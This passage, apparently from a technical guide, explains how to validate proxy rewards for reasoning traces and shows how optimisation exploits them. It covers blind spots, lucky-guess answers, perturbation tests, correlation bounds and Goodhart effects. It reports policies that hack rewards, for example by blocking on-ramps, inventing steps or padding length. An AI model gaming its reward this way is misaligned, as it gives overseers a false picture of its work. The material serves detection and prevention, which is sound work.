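A *blind spot* is a recognisable class of traces that the proxy always scores too high or always scores too low. Many blind spots arise because the proxy doesn't measure some quality. For example, a proxy that counts lines and tags gives full marks to a trace that applies the false rule about digits to 112 in three lines with every tag closed. It would give the same marks if the digit rule were true. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this as compression. A reward reduces many qualities to one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument can get the same score.

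A formula can also give points for a surface feature. A policy asked how many pens are in 12 boxes of 7 might write: "Step 1: read the problem. Step 2: note the 12 boxes. Step 3: conclude that there are 94 pens." The rule from *CLR-voyance* that counts step markers gives this full marks and gives "12 × 7 = 84" nothing. It ranks the bad trace above the good one, whereas a formula that only ignores validity would tie them. Learned scores have similar weaknesses. *RewardExplainer* (2026) identified six suspect preferences from 50 pairs of responses scored by one reward model, including preferences for redundant elaboration and polished language.

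In some subgroups, the relation between score and quality reverses. Suppose the task is to prove that a square number never leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. A sound trace goes through three cases in nearly identical sentences, so a repetition penalty lowers its score. A trace that declares the claim proved after trying two numbers repeats less, so it scores higher. The penalty may work well on most other problems, because repetition often means that the policy is making no progress. If the correlation is 0.70 on 80% of the traces and −0.80 on the rest, with the same averages and spreads in both groups, the overall correlation is 0.56 − 0.16 = 0.40. That figure alone doesn't reveal that the formula tends to give better traces lower scores in a fifth of the data.

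Finally, a formula may stop distinguishing among the best traces. The *CLR-voyance* rule reaches its maximum at three steps, so a complete proof and a proof with a missing case both score 1 if each has three markers. Suppose equal numbers of traces have ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the proxy gives them 1, 2, 3, 3 and 3. The correlation is 0.88, yet the proxy gives the same score to traces rated 3 and 5. It would therefore work poorly for best-of-n, which often means choosing among the better traces. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which model-based scores also agreed less with human judgement on higher-quality text.

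### Correct answers without sound reasoning

A correct answer that the reasoning doesn't support is an obvious candidate for a shared fault in reasoning traces. In *Towards Generalizable Reasoning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solve mathematics and programming problems several times each. A program checked the answers, and human raters checked the steps with software tools. They then sorted the traces into four groups: near ideal (both right), near miss (sound reasoning, wrong answer), lucky guess (flawed reasoning, right answer) and fully bad (both wrong).

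One paper compared an answer-only reward with two process reward models. All three correlated much more strongly with the correctness of the answer than with the validity of the reasoning. Lucky guesses scored about as high as near-ideal solutions, and near misses about as low as fully bad ones. This follows from the definition of the answer-only reward, but it is more troubling for the process reward models, which are meant to score the steps. The paper suggests that they inherit the bias from training data filtered by final answer. However, it proposes a competing reward, and it didn't test any hand-designed formula.

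The 100 traces at the start of this section could be such a sample, with 45 near-ideal traces, 10 near misses, 10 lucky guesses and 35 fully bad ones. A proxy that only checked the answer would then correlate at 0.60 with a perfect judge of reasoning. A developer can test for this by comparing the proxy's average score in the four groups. If lucky guesses score as high as near-ideal traces, the proxy adds little to the answer check.

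*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) looks more closely at the lucky guesses. Four annotators with training in advanced mathematics read 680 solutions to 170 problems by a small model trained on answers alone. They sorted the correct answers with unsound reasoning into six types:

| Fault | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | Divides by x without checking that x isn't 0 | 34 |
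| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | Tries n = 1, 2 and 3 and declares the rule proved | 21 |
| Miracle Steps | Writes x = 1003 after some confused steps, with no derivation | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
| Irrelevant error | Finds −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

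These faults differ in how easily a policy can repeat them. Cancelling the 6s works for very few fractions, but a policy can jump to the answer on any problem whose answer it has memorised. To test whether memorisation caused the Miracle Steps, the study had the model answer without reasoning and checked its 64 most likely answers. The correct answer was among them for 83% of the Miracle Steps and 63% of the other flawed solutions. This gap suggests memorisation but doesn't prove it, and its size is uncertain because there were so few Miracle Steps.

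In a larger evaluation, replacing the answer-only reward with scores from problem-specific criteria cut Miracle Steps from 175 to 50, while irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118. The study attributes the rise to longer reasoning with more checks, which creates more opportunities for harmless mistakes. An overall error rate would not have shown this shift from one kind of error to another.

A trace can also be sound and still have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Neither a formula nor a judge can detect this by reading the text alone. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut each trace off after k tokens (words or pieces of words) and made the model answer at once. With T tokens in the trace, their measure of the causal importance of reasoning is

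$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

where p_k is the probability of the model's final answer after k tokens, p_T is the probability after the whole trace, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal. If the probability ends at 0.95, a cut-off point where it was already 0.90 contributes a divergence of only 0.005, and one where it was 0.10 contributes 0.43. A CIR near 0 means that the model had settled on its answer before it wrote the reasoning.

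Their second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), concerns the text of the reasoning trace. They delete the final answer from the trace and have another model, GPT-4o-mini, work out the answer twice, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise.

Training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40 tasks with answer-only rewards lowered CIR on 19 tasks and SR on 17. Accuracy gains did not correlate significantly with changes in CIR (0.17) but did correlate with changes in SR (0.57). On tasks where both measures ended low, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well as this one.

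SR is a lenient measure. A trace with missing steps can pass if the other model fills the gaps, and a trace with an error can pass if both attempts repeat the error. A trace that merely restates the question could pass too, so Yu and colleagues also used a stricter version of SR that removes paraphrases of the question.

### Reading the largest disagreements

To find blind spots, a developer can rank the traces for each prompt by proxy score and by judge rating, sort them by the difference between the two ranks, and read perhaps 50 traces from each end of the list. The traces with the largest differences tend to include many of the judge's random errors, so it helps to have the judge rate them again before reading them. The developer then names the fault in each trace and counts how often each fault recurs.

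These counts mean little unless the developer also names the faults in a random sample of bad traces for comparison. Suppose a fifth of all bad traces contain an arithmetic slip. Among ten bad traces with high scores, three or more would contain one 32% of the time by chance, but seven or more would do so less than 0.1% of the time.

A model can do some of the reading. *BiasScope* (2026), which looks for biases in judges, has a "teacher" model name the bias behind each wrong verdict, then merges duplicates and removes biases already on a list. The Miracle Steps study also started from a list that a model drafted, but its annotators could mark a fault as "Other" and describe it. The researchers then revised the list to include these cases.

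Once there is a list, Egashira and colleagues' work suggests which faults to fix first. For a pattern t, they average the true advantage over the set S_t of outputs that contain it:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

In the experiments, rewarding a frequent pattern made training collapse when the pattern's C(t) was negative, and held accuracy below the level reached with a perfect checker when it was positive. Rare patterns with a negative C(t) died out. A developer can estimate C(t) from the judge's ratings. These results come from short phrases in an arithmetic task, so they are only a rough guide for a fault like an invented lemma.

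### Splitting the correlation

Computing the correlation separately for each subject, difficulty level and length range can reveal groups where it reverses. Errors can also be concentrated in one group. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that wrongly rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) measures where a test suite wrongly accepts programs for each programming task before training starts.

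This method can only find a reversal in a stratum that someone thought to define. Small strata also give imprecise figures. If a developer tests twenty strata at the 5% level, about one will look unusual by chance.

The developer can also split the judge's rating into separate marks for clarity and validity. Suppose the overall rating is the average of these two marks, which have equal spreads and are uncorrelated. A proxy that correlates at 0.57 with clarity and 0 with validity then correlates at 0.40 with the average. Separate marks would show that the proxy does not track validity, provided that the judge assesses each quality independently. A judge that likes a trace's style may raise all of the trace's marks, and the proxy will then appear to measure validity as well.

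### Testing for length

The partial correlation described earlier removes only the linear effect of length. If the formula and the judge both favour traces of 200 to 400 words, much of the agreement due to length may remain. Comparing only traces of similar length avoids this problem.

Another useful check is to score the same traces by word count alone and compute the same coefficient. If the formula reaches 0.40 and word count reaches 0.38, the formula may add almost nothing. Mei and colleagues' score passed this test easily, because length correlated only weakly, and negatively, with the ratings.

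Neither test covers other surface features, such as headings or connecting words, so a stronger baseline would combine several of them.

### Editing a sound trace

Another approach is to take a trace that experts have confirmed as sound, damage one step, and score it again. He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used this method on automatic metrics for written text in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*. They inserted a known error into good texts, and a metric failed if its average score didn't fall. Replacing ten tokens at the start of each text with random ones lowered one version of the metric MAUVE only from 0.961 to 0.949, but doing the same at the end lowered it to 0.005. Two metrics also rated texts made of randomly chosen common four-word phrases above real paragraphs.

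Useful edits to a reasoning trace include changing a sign, deleting a step the conclusion needs, and replacing a true lemma with a false one. The developer should make two versions of each numerical edit, one that leaves the later lines unchanged and one that carries the wrong value through to the end. A formula may detect the error in the first version only because the trace contradicts itself.

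The test should also include harmless edits. *AutoMetrics* (2025) measures both sensitivity, whether damaging a text lowers its score, and stability, whether rewording it leaves the score about the same. A metric can also be sensitive to some types of edit and not others. *WorkflowPerturb* (2026) tested metrics for multi-step plans and found that one metric's score changed a lot when steps were missing or compressed, but hardly at all when descriptions were changed.

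A line counter needs no test, since its code shows that changing a sign can't affect the score. Edits are more informative for complicated formulas such as TRACE. But they cover only the faults the developer thought of, and an artificial error may be easier to spot than one that a policy makes and then follows with ten lines of justification.

### Auditing the top scorers

Best-of-n and training both favour high-scoring traces, so errors among those traces do the most harm. In the example, 10 of the 55 high-scoring traces are bad, or 18%. If the proxy used a finer scale and gave its highest scores to traces with invented lemmas, the top ten traces would all be bad while the overall correlation stayed moderate. A developer can check for this by generating many traces per prompt, taking the top scorer for each, and having experts read a random sample of them.

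The Miracle Steps study shows why this is worth doing even for a good score. Its criteria-based reward model scored solutions from 0 to 10. The share with unsound reasoning fell from 98.2% at a score of 0 to 17.6% at 10, so the scores were clearly informative, but some solutions with unsound reasoning still got full marks.

If experts read 50 independent top-scoring traces and find no flaw, the true share of flawed traces could still be almost 6%. To lower that limit to 1%, they would need to read about 300 traces without finding a flaw. The audit also covers only traces from the current policy, and a flaw that is rare now can become common once training begins.

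### Faults that the judge misses too

Reading disagreements and splitting the correlation both treat the judge's ratings as correct. If the judge also approves of invented lemmas, the ten traces in the example no longer count as disagreements. The table then has 55 good traces with high scores, 10 good with low scores, 35 bad with low scores and no bad trace with a high score. The correlation rises from 0.60 to 0.81, so the validation looks better because the judge makes the same error as the proxy.

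Adding judges helps only partly, since *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) found that a jury keeps the blind spots its members share. *Judging the Judges* warns that when judges disagree about a trace, one may have been the only one to notice a real problem, so discarding those traces can make things worse.

Edited traces avoid this dependence because the developer knows where the fault is, so the judge should rate them too. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) tests judges of images and text this way, counting how often a judge's score stays the same after an edit that should lower it.

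Expert readers can also catch faults that nobody planned for, if they read some traces that the proxy and the judge both rated highly. In the Miracle Steps study, the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was given a description of the known faults and missed only 9 of the 304 solutions that annotators had found flawed. But it also flagged 93 of the 555 that they had accepted, so a proxy that correctly rewarded those 93 would have looked wrong against the judge.

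## What a correlation guarantees once the reward is optimised

Suppose a policy writes four different traces for a prompt with equal probability. The proxy scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4, and their true quality, in the same order, is 1, 3, 4 and 2. The correlation between proxy score and true quality is 0.40. Training on the proxy makes the fourth trace more common. If training continues until the policy writes nothing else, the average proxy score rises from 2.5 to 4, but the average quality falls from 2.5 to 2.

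If training stops earlier, when the policy writes the four traces 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the time, the average proxy score is 3 and the average quality has risen to 2.7. The same proxy can therefore raise or lower average quality, depending on how far training goes. The correlation of 0.40 weights each trace by how often the starting policy writes it, and training changes those frequencies. In practice, the trace that the policy ends up writing most often may also have been too rare at the start to appear in the validation sample.

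### What counts as reward hacking

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines two terms relative to a base policy, which for a language model is the model before it is optimised for the proxy. An *r-correlated proxy* is a reward that has a positive correlation r with the target over the base policy's outputs. *Reward hacking* occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy scores lower on the target, on average, than the base policy.

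The first definition excludes rewards that never had anything to do with the target. Training on the negated target would give terrible results, but few people would call that hacking. Under the second, a policy isn't hacking if it improves the target by less than it could have, or if its target score rises by ten points and then falls by three. Many people use the term more loosely, for any rise in the proxy that comes with a fall in the target.

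Their main example is a traffic simulator in which a few automated cars drive among many human drivers. The target is a short total commute, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, faster traffic means shorter commutes. But a policy optimised for average speed learned to block the on-ramps with its automated cars. Traffic on the highway then moved freely, which raised the average speed, while the cars on the ramps stood still and their commutes became arbitrarily long.

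Laidlaw and colleagues studied four other tasks: setting pandemic restrictions, dosing insulin, fine-tuning a language model on a learned reward, and a toy world in which a robot waters tomatoes. In all five, the proxy correlated positively with the target under the base policy, and optimising the proxy alone brought the target far below the base policy's level. They also trained policies with a penalty for moving away from the base policy, measured by either chi-squared (χ²) divergence or KL divergence. The table gives the average target for the best version of each penalty; higher is better.

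| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | With χ² penalty | With KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −1.25 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.68 | −10.24 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −48.9 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | 16.81 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 7.07 |

The last two columns are optimistic, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty by looking at the target, which a developer normally can't observe. In the language-model task, the target was the score of a larger reward model. They didn't train a policy directly on that score because they found that, with enough optimisation, a policy could hack it too.

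### How much improvement the correlation assures

Chi-squared divergence compares the probability π(y) of each output y under the trained policy with its probability π₀(y) under the starting policy:

$$\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} - 1\right] = \sum_y \frac{(\pi(y)-\pi_0(y))^2}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The chi-squared divergence is 0 if the policy has not changed. In the example with four traces, it is 0.20 for the policy that stopped early and 3 for the one that writes only the fourth trace. KL divergence averages the logarithm of π(y)/π₀(y) rather than the ratio itself, so it grows much more slowly when a rare output becomes common.

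Let g be the rise in the average proxy score and t the rise in the average target, each in standard deviations under the starting policy. Theorem 5.1 of Laidlaw and colleagues gives a lower limit for t:

$$t \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(g - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The guarantee requires that the starting policy could produce anything the trained policy produces. The target is sure to improve only if g is greater than √((1 − r²)χ²).

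A simple way to derive this threshold is to standardise both scores and split the target T into the part that a straight line predicts from the proxy P and a remainder E:

$$T = rP + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,E$$

Under the starting policy, E has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and it doesn't correlate with P. Training raises the average of P by g and changes the average of E by some unknown amount e, so t = rg + √(1 − r²) e. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of policy can't move the average of any standardised quantity by more than √χ². Because P and E are uncorrelated, they share this allowance, and g² + e² is at most χ². In the worst case e is −√(χ² − g²), which gives

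$$t \;\ge\; rg - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}$$

The right-hand side is positive exactly when g is greater than √((1 − r²)χ²). Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) derived this version of the limit in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. Their version has the same threshold as Theorem 5.1 but allows a smaller loss when the gain is below that threshold.

The gain g can't exceed √χ², so for a given r the threshold is a fixed share of the largest gain possible at each divergence. That share is √0.84, or 92%, at r = 0.40 and 44% at r = 0.90. In the example, the policy that stopped early has a gain of 0.45, the largest possible at its divergence, so improvement was certain. The policy that writes only the fourth trace has a gain of 1.34, below the 1.59 needed to guarantee improvement.

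A correlation that misses the threshold can't rule out a fall in the target, but it doesn't mean the target will fall. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any r between 0 and 1 there are problems in which some policy improves both proxy and target, yet the limit in their theorem never rises above zero.

For a model that answers each prompt once, a developer should use the within-prompt correlation in these formulas. Training doesn't change which prompts the model receives, so subtracting each prompt's average from both scores leaves the gains unchanged. The theorem then holds with the within-prompt correlation and within-prompt standard deviations. The global correlation is also valid, but the result can be useless. In the earlier example with two prompts, the global correlation was 0.90 even though the proxy reversed the order within each prompt. Always picking the top scorer there gives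 a gain of 0.28 global standard deviations, which is below the threshold of 0.63. The correlation must also be computed for the whole reward, so if the developer adds the proxy to an answer check, the relevant correlation is between that sum and the target.

### Best-of-4 as a worked case

Best-of-n is a useful test because its divergence is easy to calculate. If the proxy scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution, the highest of four is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, so g is 1.03. If u is the share of traces that score lower than a given trace, best-of-4 multiplies that trace's probability by 4u³. The top trace becomes four times as likely, and the median trace becomes half as likely. Under the starting policy, the average of the squared multiplier is 16/7, so χ² is 9/7 and its square root is 1.13.

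With r = 0.40, the threshold is 0.92 × 1.13 = 1.04. The gain of 1.03 is just below that, so the correlation doesn't guarantee any improvement even from selection this mild.

A second calculation, which assumes that the average target rises linearly with the proxy, gives a more hopeful answer. Under that assumption, the remainder E averages 0 at every proxy score, so picking a high score keeps its average at 0 and the expected gain in the target is 0.40 × 1.03 = 0.41 standard deviations. The table extends both calculations to other values of n.

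| n | Proxy gain | r needed to assure improvement | Target gain at r = 0.40, straight line | Target gain at r = 0.40, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.21 | +0.23 | +0.11 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.42 | +0.41 | −0.02 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.62 | +0.57 | −0.45 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.76 | +0.71 | −1.16 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 0.91 | +0.94 | −3.71 |

The last two columns differ only in the shape of the relation between proxy and target. In the worst case for best-of-4, apart from a few extreme traces, the target is highest for traces with roughly average proxy scores. It is below average for traces with proxy scores between about 0.8 and 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, and more than half of the traces that best-of-4 picks fall in that range. The overall correlation is still 0.40 because traces with very low proxy scores also have very low target values. A formula that detects broken traces well but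 favours padded ones over concise ones could behave a little like this.

A developer can check the shape of the relationship by subtracting each prompt's average proxy score from its traces' scores, sorting the validation traces into bins by the result, and plotting the average judge rating in each bin. If the curve still rises in the top bins, the straight-line estimate is roughly right for best-of-n. Best-of-n selects only by score, so traces with equal scores keep their relative frequencies, and the average judge rating at each score stays the same.

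Training can change the mix of traces at a given proxy score, because updates may favour kinds that are easier for the policy to learn. If invented lemmas are easier to write than real proofs and score the same, the average target at that score falls. A validation sample in which the target rises with the proxy can't rule this out.

### Hacking despite positive correlations

Experiments had found reward hacking with positively correlated proxies before these bounds existed. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine flawed proxies in an Atari game and in simulations of traffic, Covid restrictions and insulin dosing. Five of the proxies led to a fall in the target, which in four cases came suddenly as the agent's neural network grew. For example, an automated car with a small network merged onto a highway and slowed the other cars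 a little, while one with a large network stopped on the ramp, which raised the average speed but left its passengers stuck.

To test whether the proxies had been bad from the start, Pan and colleagues computed Pearson's r over 30 simulated runs for an agent from the first 1% of training and for the one that reached the highest proxy reward. The correlation was lower for the later agent but still clearly positive, except for average speed in merging traffic, where it was negative. Laidlaw and colleagues found a positive correlation for what seems to be the same proxy, but they measured it over single moments of human-like driving, so the sign may depend on the policy and on what counts as one data point.

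The correlation can stay high after hacking because it doesn't depend on the average scores. It wouldn't change if every run scored 10 points more on the proxy and 10 points less on the target.

The correlations were still somewhat informative. The proxies that correlated very strongly with the target didn't lead to hacking, and the one that correlated negatively led to the worst hacking. But a correlation estimated from only 30 runs is imprecise. For an r of 0.70, the 95% confidence interval is 0.45 to 0.85.

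### Errors with heavy tails

A relation that looks linear in a few thousand traces can break down at scores too rare to appear among them. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) studied this in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* by writing the proxy as the target plus an error and keeping only outputs with ever higher proxy scores. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it.

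If target and error are independent and both normal, the target keeps rising as selection gets stricter, while the correlation among the selected outputs falls very slowly towards zero. This decline is ordinary range restriction and isn't by itself a sign of trouble. With r = 0.40 and normal scores, the correlation within the top quarter of proxy scores is only 0.21, even though the relationship between proxy and target is as linear there as anywhere else.

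The result changes if the error follows a power law, so that an error ten times as large is perhaps a thousand times rarer instead of practically impossible. El-Mhamdi and Hoang combined such an error with a target that ranges from 0 to 1. Mild selection raises the target, but increasingly strict selection brings it back down to its average without selection. The target can add at most 1 to the proxy score, so a score of 50 is almost no evidence of the target's value. This isn't reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, because the target never drops below its average without selection.

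As a rough rule, El-Mhamdi and Hoang advise keeping at least a share √(1/r² − 1) of the candidates when errors have heavy tails, where r is the correlation. That is about half of them at r = 0.90 and 14% at r = 0.99. At r = 0.40 the formula gives more than 100%, so it doesn't support any selection. The rule comes from a few specific distributions, and in one of their cases the harm began only when selection was far stricter than the rule's limit.

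El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation system whose users come to prefer whatever it shows them. The proxy underestimated this effect but still had a correlation of 0.8 with the target. Out of 100,000 versions of the system, the one with the best proxy score had a target value of 986, while the best target value was 56,539. They call the example suggestive and don't treat it as evidence about real systems.

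Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked whether a KL penalty prevents such failures. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. They prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, some policies reach an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that policy. If the target is light-tailed, it stays near its starting level under these policies.

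Suppose one output in a million gets a proxy score of 10,000, and training makes it one in a thousand. The average score rises by about 10, while the KL divergence is only 0.006. The χ² divergence is about 1.0, so a χ² penalty would be far stricter. The gain is at most one standard deviation, because that rare output contributes 10 points to the standard deviation. But a developer who estimates the standard deviation and r from 5,000 traces will almost certainly never see that output, so both estimates will be far off.

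These theorems depend on conditions that differ in how likely they are to hold for a real proxy:

| Conditions | Target as selection gets stricter | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Error independent of the target with a very light tail; target has no upper limit | Rises without limit | Kwa and colleagues |
| Error independent with a heavy tail, much heavier than the target's | Returns to its starting average | Kwa and colleagues |
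| Error averages zero at every level of the target, but its tail is heaviest where the target is worst | Falls without limit | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |

Many hand-designed formulas, including the format rewards and the step counter described earlier, can't have heavy tails because they have a maximum. A formula that adds a tenth of a point for every line is bounded only by the length limit on the output. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules out their catastrophic case, so capping each term is a simple precaution.

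A cap doesn't make the error independent of the target, though, and independence is the less plausible assumption. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, the target is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Outputs within one standard deviation of the average get a normal error with a standard deviation of 2, and all others get none. Neither the target nor the error has a heavy tail, the error averages zero at every level of the target, and r is 0.52. But the highest proxy scores go to mediocre outputs with large errors, so the average target value of the selected outputs levels off as selection gets stricter. Kwa and colleagues give its limit as 0. Direct calculation gives 1, because the better of the mediocre outputs need less error to reach the same proxy score.

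They also tested two learned reward models and found scores that mostly looked light-tailed. They cite 2023 experiments in which optimising small reward models eventually lowered the target, and they suspect that dependent errors caused the decline.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that target and error are independent. If the two are jointly normal and the target varies more than the error, the target keeps rising as the proxy is optimised, whether or not they are correlated. This fits the best-of-4 calculation, because joint normality makes the relation between proxy and target linear. They also constructed a heavy-tailed case in which large errors coincide with low target values, and optimisation drives the target to its minimum. The target falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, so the thickness of the tail alone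 doesn't determine how much harm optimisation does.

### Training against the worst possible target

Liu and colleagues train the policy to do as well as possible on its worst-case target, chosen from all targets that have correlation r with the proxy under the starting policy. The worst target for a given policy has a formula, so the problem reduces to maximising the lower limit derived above, rg − √(1 − r²)√(χ² − g²). In each round, they collect outputs from the current policy, estimate g and χ², and update the policy to raise this limit.

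In the same five tasks, the method had better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty, and Liu and colleagues describe its results on the actual target as competitive. The method optimises for the worst case, which partly explains its advantage there. Liu and colleagues also left out trajectories in which a policy did things that the starting policy never does, and reported separately how often that happened. A correlation measured beforehand gives no information about such behaviour.

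The method needs a value for r, which Liu and colleagues didn't measure. They trained with several values and kept the one that gave the best worst-case result. The chosen value ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. Choosing r this way avoids looking at the target, but r then acts as a setting for how cautious the training should be. A developer therefore couldn't insert the 0.40 from a validation and expect the method to work best at that value.

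A variant assumes that the target is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration in the traffic task. It shows designers where the proxy is vulnerable by finding the weights that would hurt the policy most. This seems to suit hand-designed rewards, which are usually weighted sums, but the variant lost much of its advantage when the test included features missing from training. For reasoning traces, the missing feature would often be the most important one, whether the argument is valid.

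### Staying near the starting policy

These results all support keeping the policy close to where it started. Suppose the proxy is normally distributed and training multiplies the probability of each trace by e^{βp}, where p is its standardised score, then rescales the total to 1. The resulting policy maximises the expected proxy minus a KL penalty. Its gain is β, and its χ² is e^{β²} − 1. At β = 0.30, the gain is 98% of the largest possible at that divergence, above the 92% that r = 0.40 requires. The target is then guaranteed to rise by at least 0.06 standard deviations, and it rises by 0.12 if its relation to the proxy is linear. Some rise in the target is guaranteed until the proxy has risen by 0.58 standard deviations, or by 1.65 if r is 0.90.

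For small changes, even a moderate correlation is informative, because the policy can do little except follow the proxy. In real training, however, the same parameters produce every trace, so an update that favours numbered steps may also change the vocabulary or sentence length. Such side effects raise χ² without raising the proxy, and the gain falls further below the largest possible.

Agents that act over many steps need a broader measure of distance from the base policy. In the insulin task, a policy that gave only slightly less insulin at each step let the patient's glucose drift far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise changes in the situations the policy reaches as well as changes in its choices. In their two hardest cases, insulin and the pandemic, penalising changes in choices alone did not improve on the base policy. For a model that writes one answer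 per prompt, the two penalties are the same.

### Why the threshold is hard to use

The r in the theorem is the true correlation with the target, which a developer can only estimate. If 100 independent traces give an observed correlation of 0.40, the confidence interval for r runs from 0.22 to 0.55, so the required share of the largest gain could be anywhere from 98% to 84%. Best-of-4 reaches 91%, so the developer can't tell from this sample whether best-of-4 is safe.

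The estimated correlation also usually measures agreement with a judge, so any guarantee from the theorem applies to the judge's ratings. Expert ratings of the same traces could fall while the judge's rise. Correcting for the judge's random errors, which raised the correlation from 0.40 to 0.48 in the earlier example, would let best-of-4 just pass the threshold, but persistent errors that the judge shares with the proxy make the estimate too high.

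Divergence is the hardest part to measure. In their simulations, Laidlaw and colleagues had to train a second network, a discriminator, to tell the two policies' behaviour apart, and they estimated the χ² divergence from its output. Liu and colleagues found that the discriminator was undertrained, so the penalised policy still reached situations that the starting policy never did. Training the discriminator more reduced the problem.

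A language model's developer can compute π(y)/π₀(y) for any single trace from the two models' token probabilities. The average ratio is still hard to estimate, because a few traces with very large ratios dominate it, but it has a lower limit because χ² is always at least e^{KL} − 1. If the logarithm of the ratio averages only 0.01 per token, the KL divergence over a trace of 1,000 tokens is 10, and χ² is at least 22,000. The proxy would then have to rise by 136 standard deviations at r = 0.40, or 21 at r = 0.99, to guarantee any improvement in the target. For long traces, then, a correlation measured before training can't guarantee that the trained policy is better, even with a nearly perfect proxy, so the developer has to measure the target again on traces from the new policy.

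## Checking the proxy during and after training

The most direct way to learn how a proxy affects quality is to train on it and measure quality during training. The developer saves a version of the policy, called a *checkpoint*, every few hundred updates. Each checkpoint answers the same held-out prompts, and the developer scores the new traces with both the proxy and a reference, such as a judge. If both averages rise, training on the proxy has helped so far, at least according to the reference. If the proxy's average rises while the reference's falls, the policy is exploiting an error in the proxy. The *checkpoint correlation* is the correlation between the two averages across checkpoints.

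### Four formulas tested by training

Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, ran an early version of this test on hand-designed rewards. They wanted to know whether a few readable features could replace a learned reward model for helpfulness. For a question x, a response ŷ and a reference answer y, the features are:

$$L = \frac{\text{words in } \hat{y}}{100}, \qquad U = \frac{\text{distinct three-word sequences in } \hat{y}}{\text{all three-word sequences in } \hat{y}}, \qquad Q = M(x)\cdot M(\hat{y}), \qquad A = M(y)\cdot M(\hat{y})$$

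M is a small network that turns a text into a vector, so Q is high when the response is about the same thing as the question, and A is high when it resembles the reference answer. The full reward depends on the type of question:

$$R = \begin{cases} L \cdot U \cdot Q & \text{if the question is open-ended} \\ U \cdot f(A) & \text{if it is closed} \end{cases}$$

Here f stretches A to the same range as L. GPT-4 classified questions as open-ended, such as how to make a good first impression, or closed, such as how many films a franchise has. Kim and Seo agreed with about 83% of its classifications on 100 samples.

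Multiplying the features closes some loopholes. A response of 200 words without repetition has L = 2 and U = 1. Repeating the text once doubles L to 4 but halves U to about 0.5, so the product stays at about 2. Adding 200 new words about something else would still double the product, which is why the formula also needs Q. Length adds nothing to the reward for a closed question.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on questions from the Anthropic-HH dataset, and a second model on questions from AlpacaFarm. They used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a predecessor of GRPO, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Every 500 steps, up to 5,000, they used both the formula and StarlingRM-34B, a strong reward model that served as the reference, to score responses to 805 prompts. The last column of the table gives each formula's accuracy on RewardBench, a public set of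 response pairs in which one response is known to be better.

| Reward | Pearson, Anthropic-HH | Spearman, Anthropic-HH | Pearson, AlpacaFarm | Spearman, AlpacaFarm | RewardBench accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | −0.77 | −0.66 | −0.52 | −0.58 | 52.2 |
| L · U | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 51.2 |
| L · U · Q | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 45.4 |
| Full reward | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 59.5 |

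Rewarding length alone raised the reference score for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps, but the reference score then fell for the rest of training while the proxy kept rising. Kim and Seo point out that an earlier study reported good results from a length reward but trained for at most 400 steps. A developer who stopped at that point would have concluded that the reward worked.

### What a checkpoint correlation can hide

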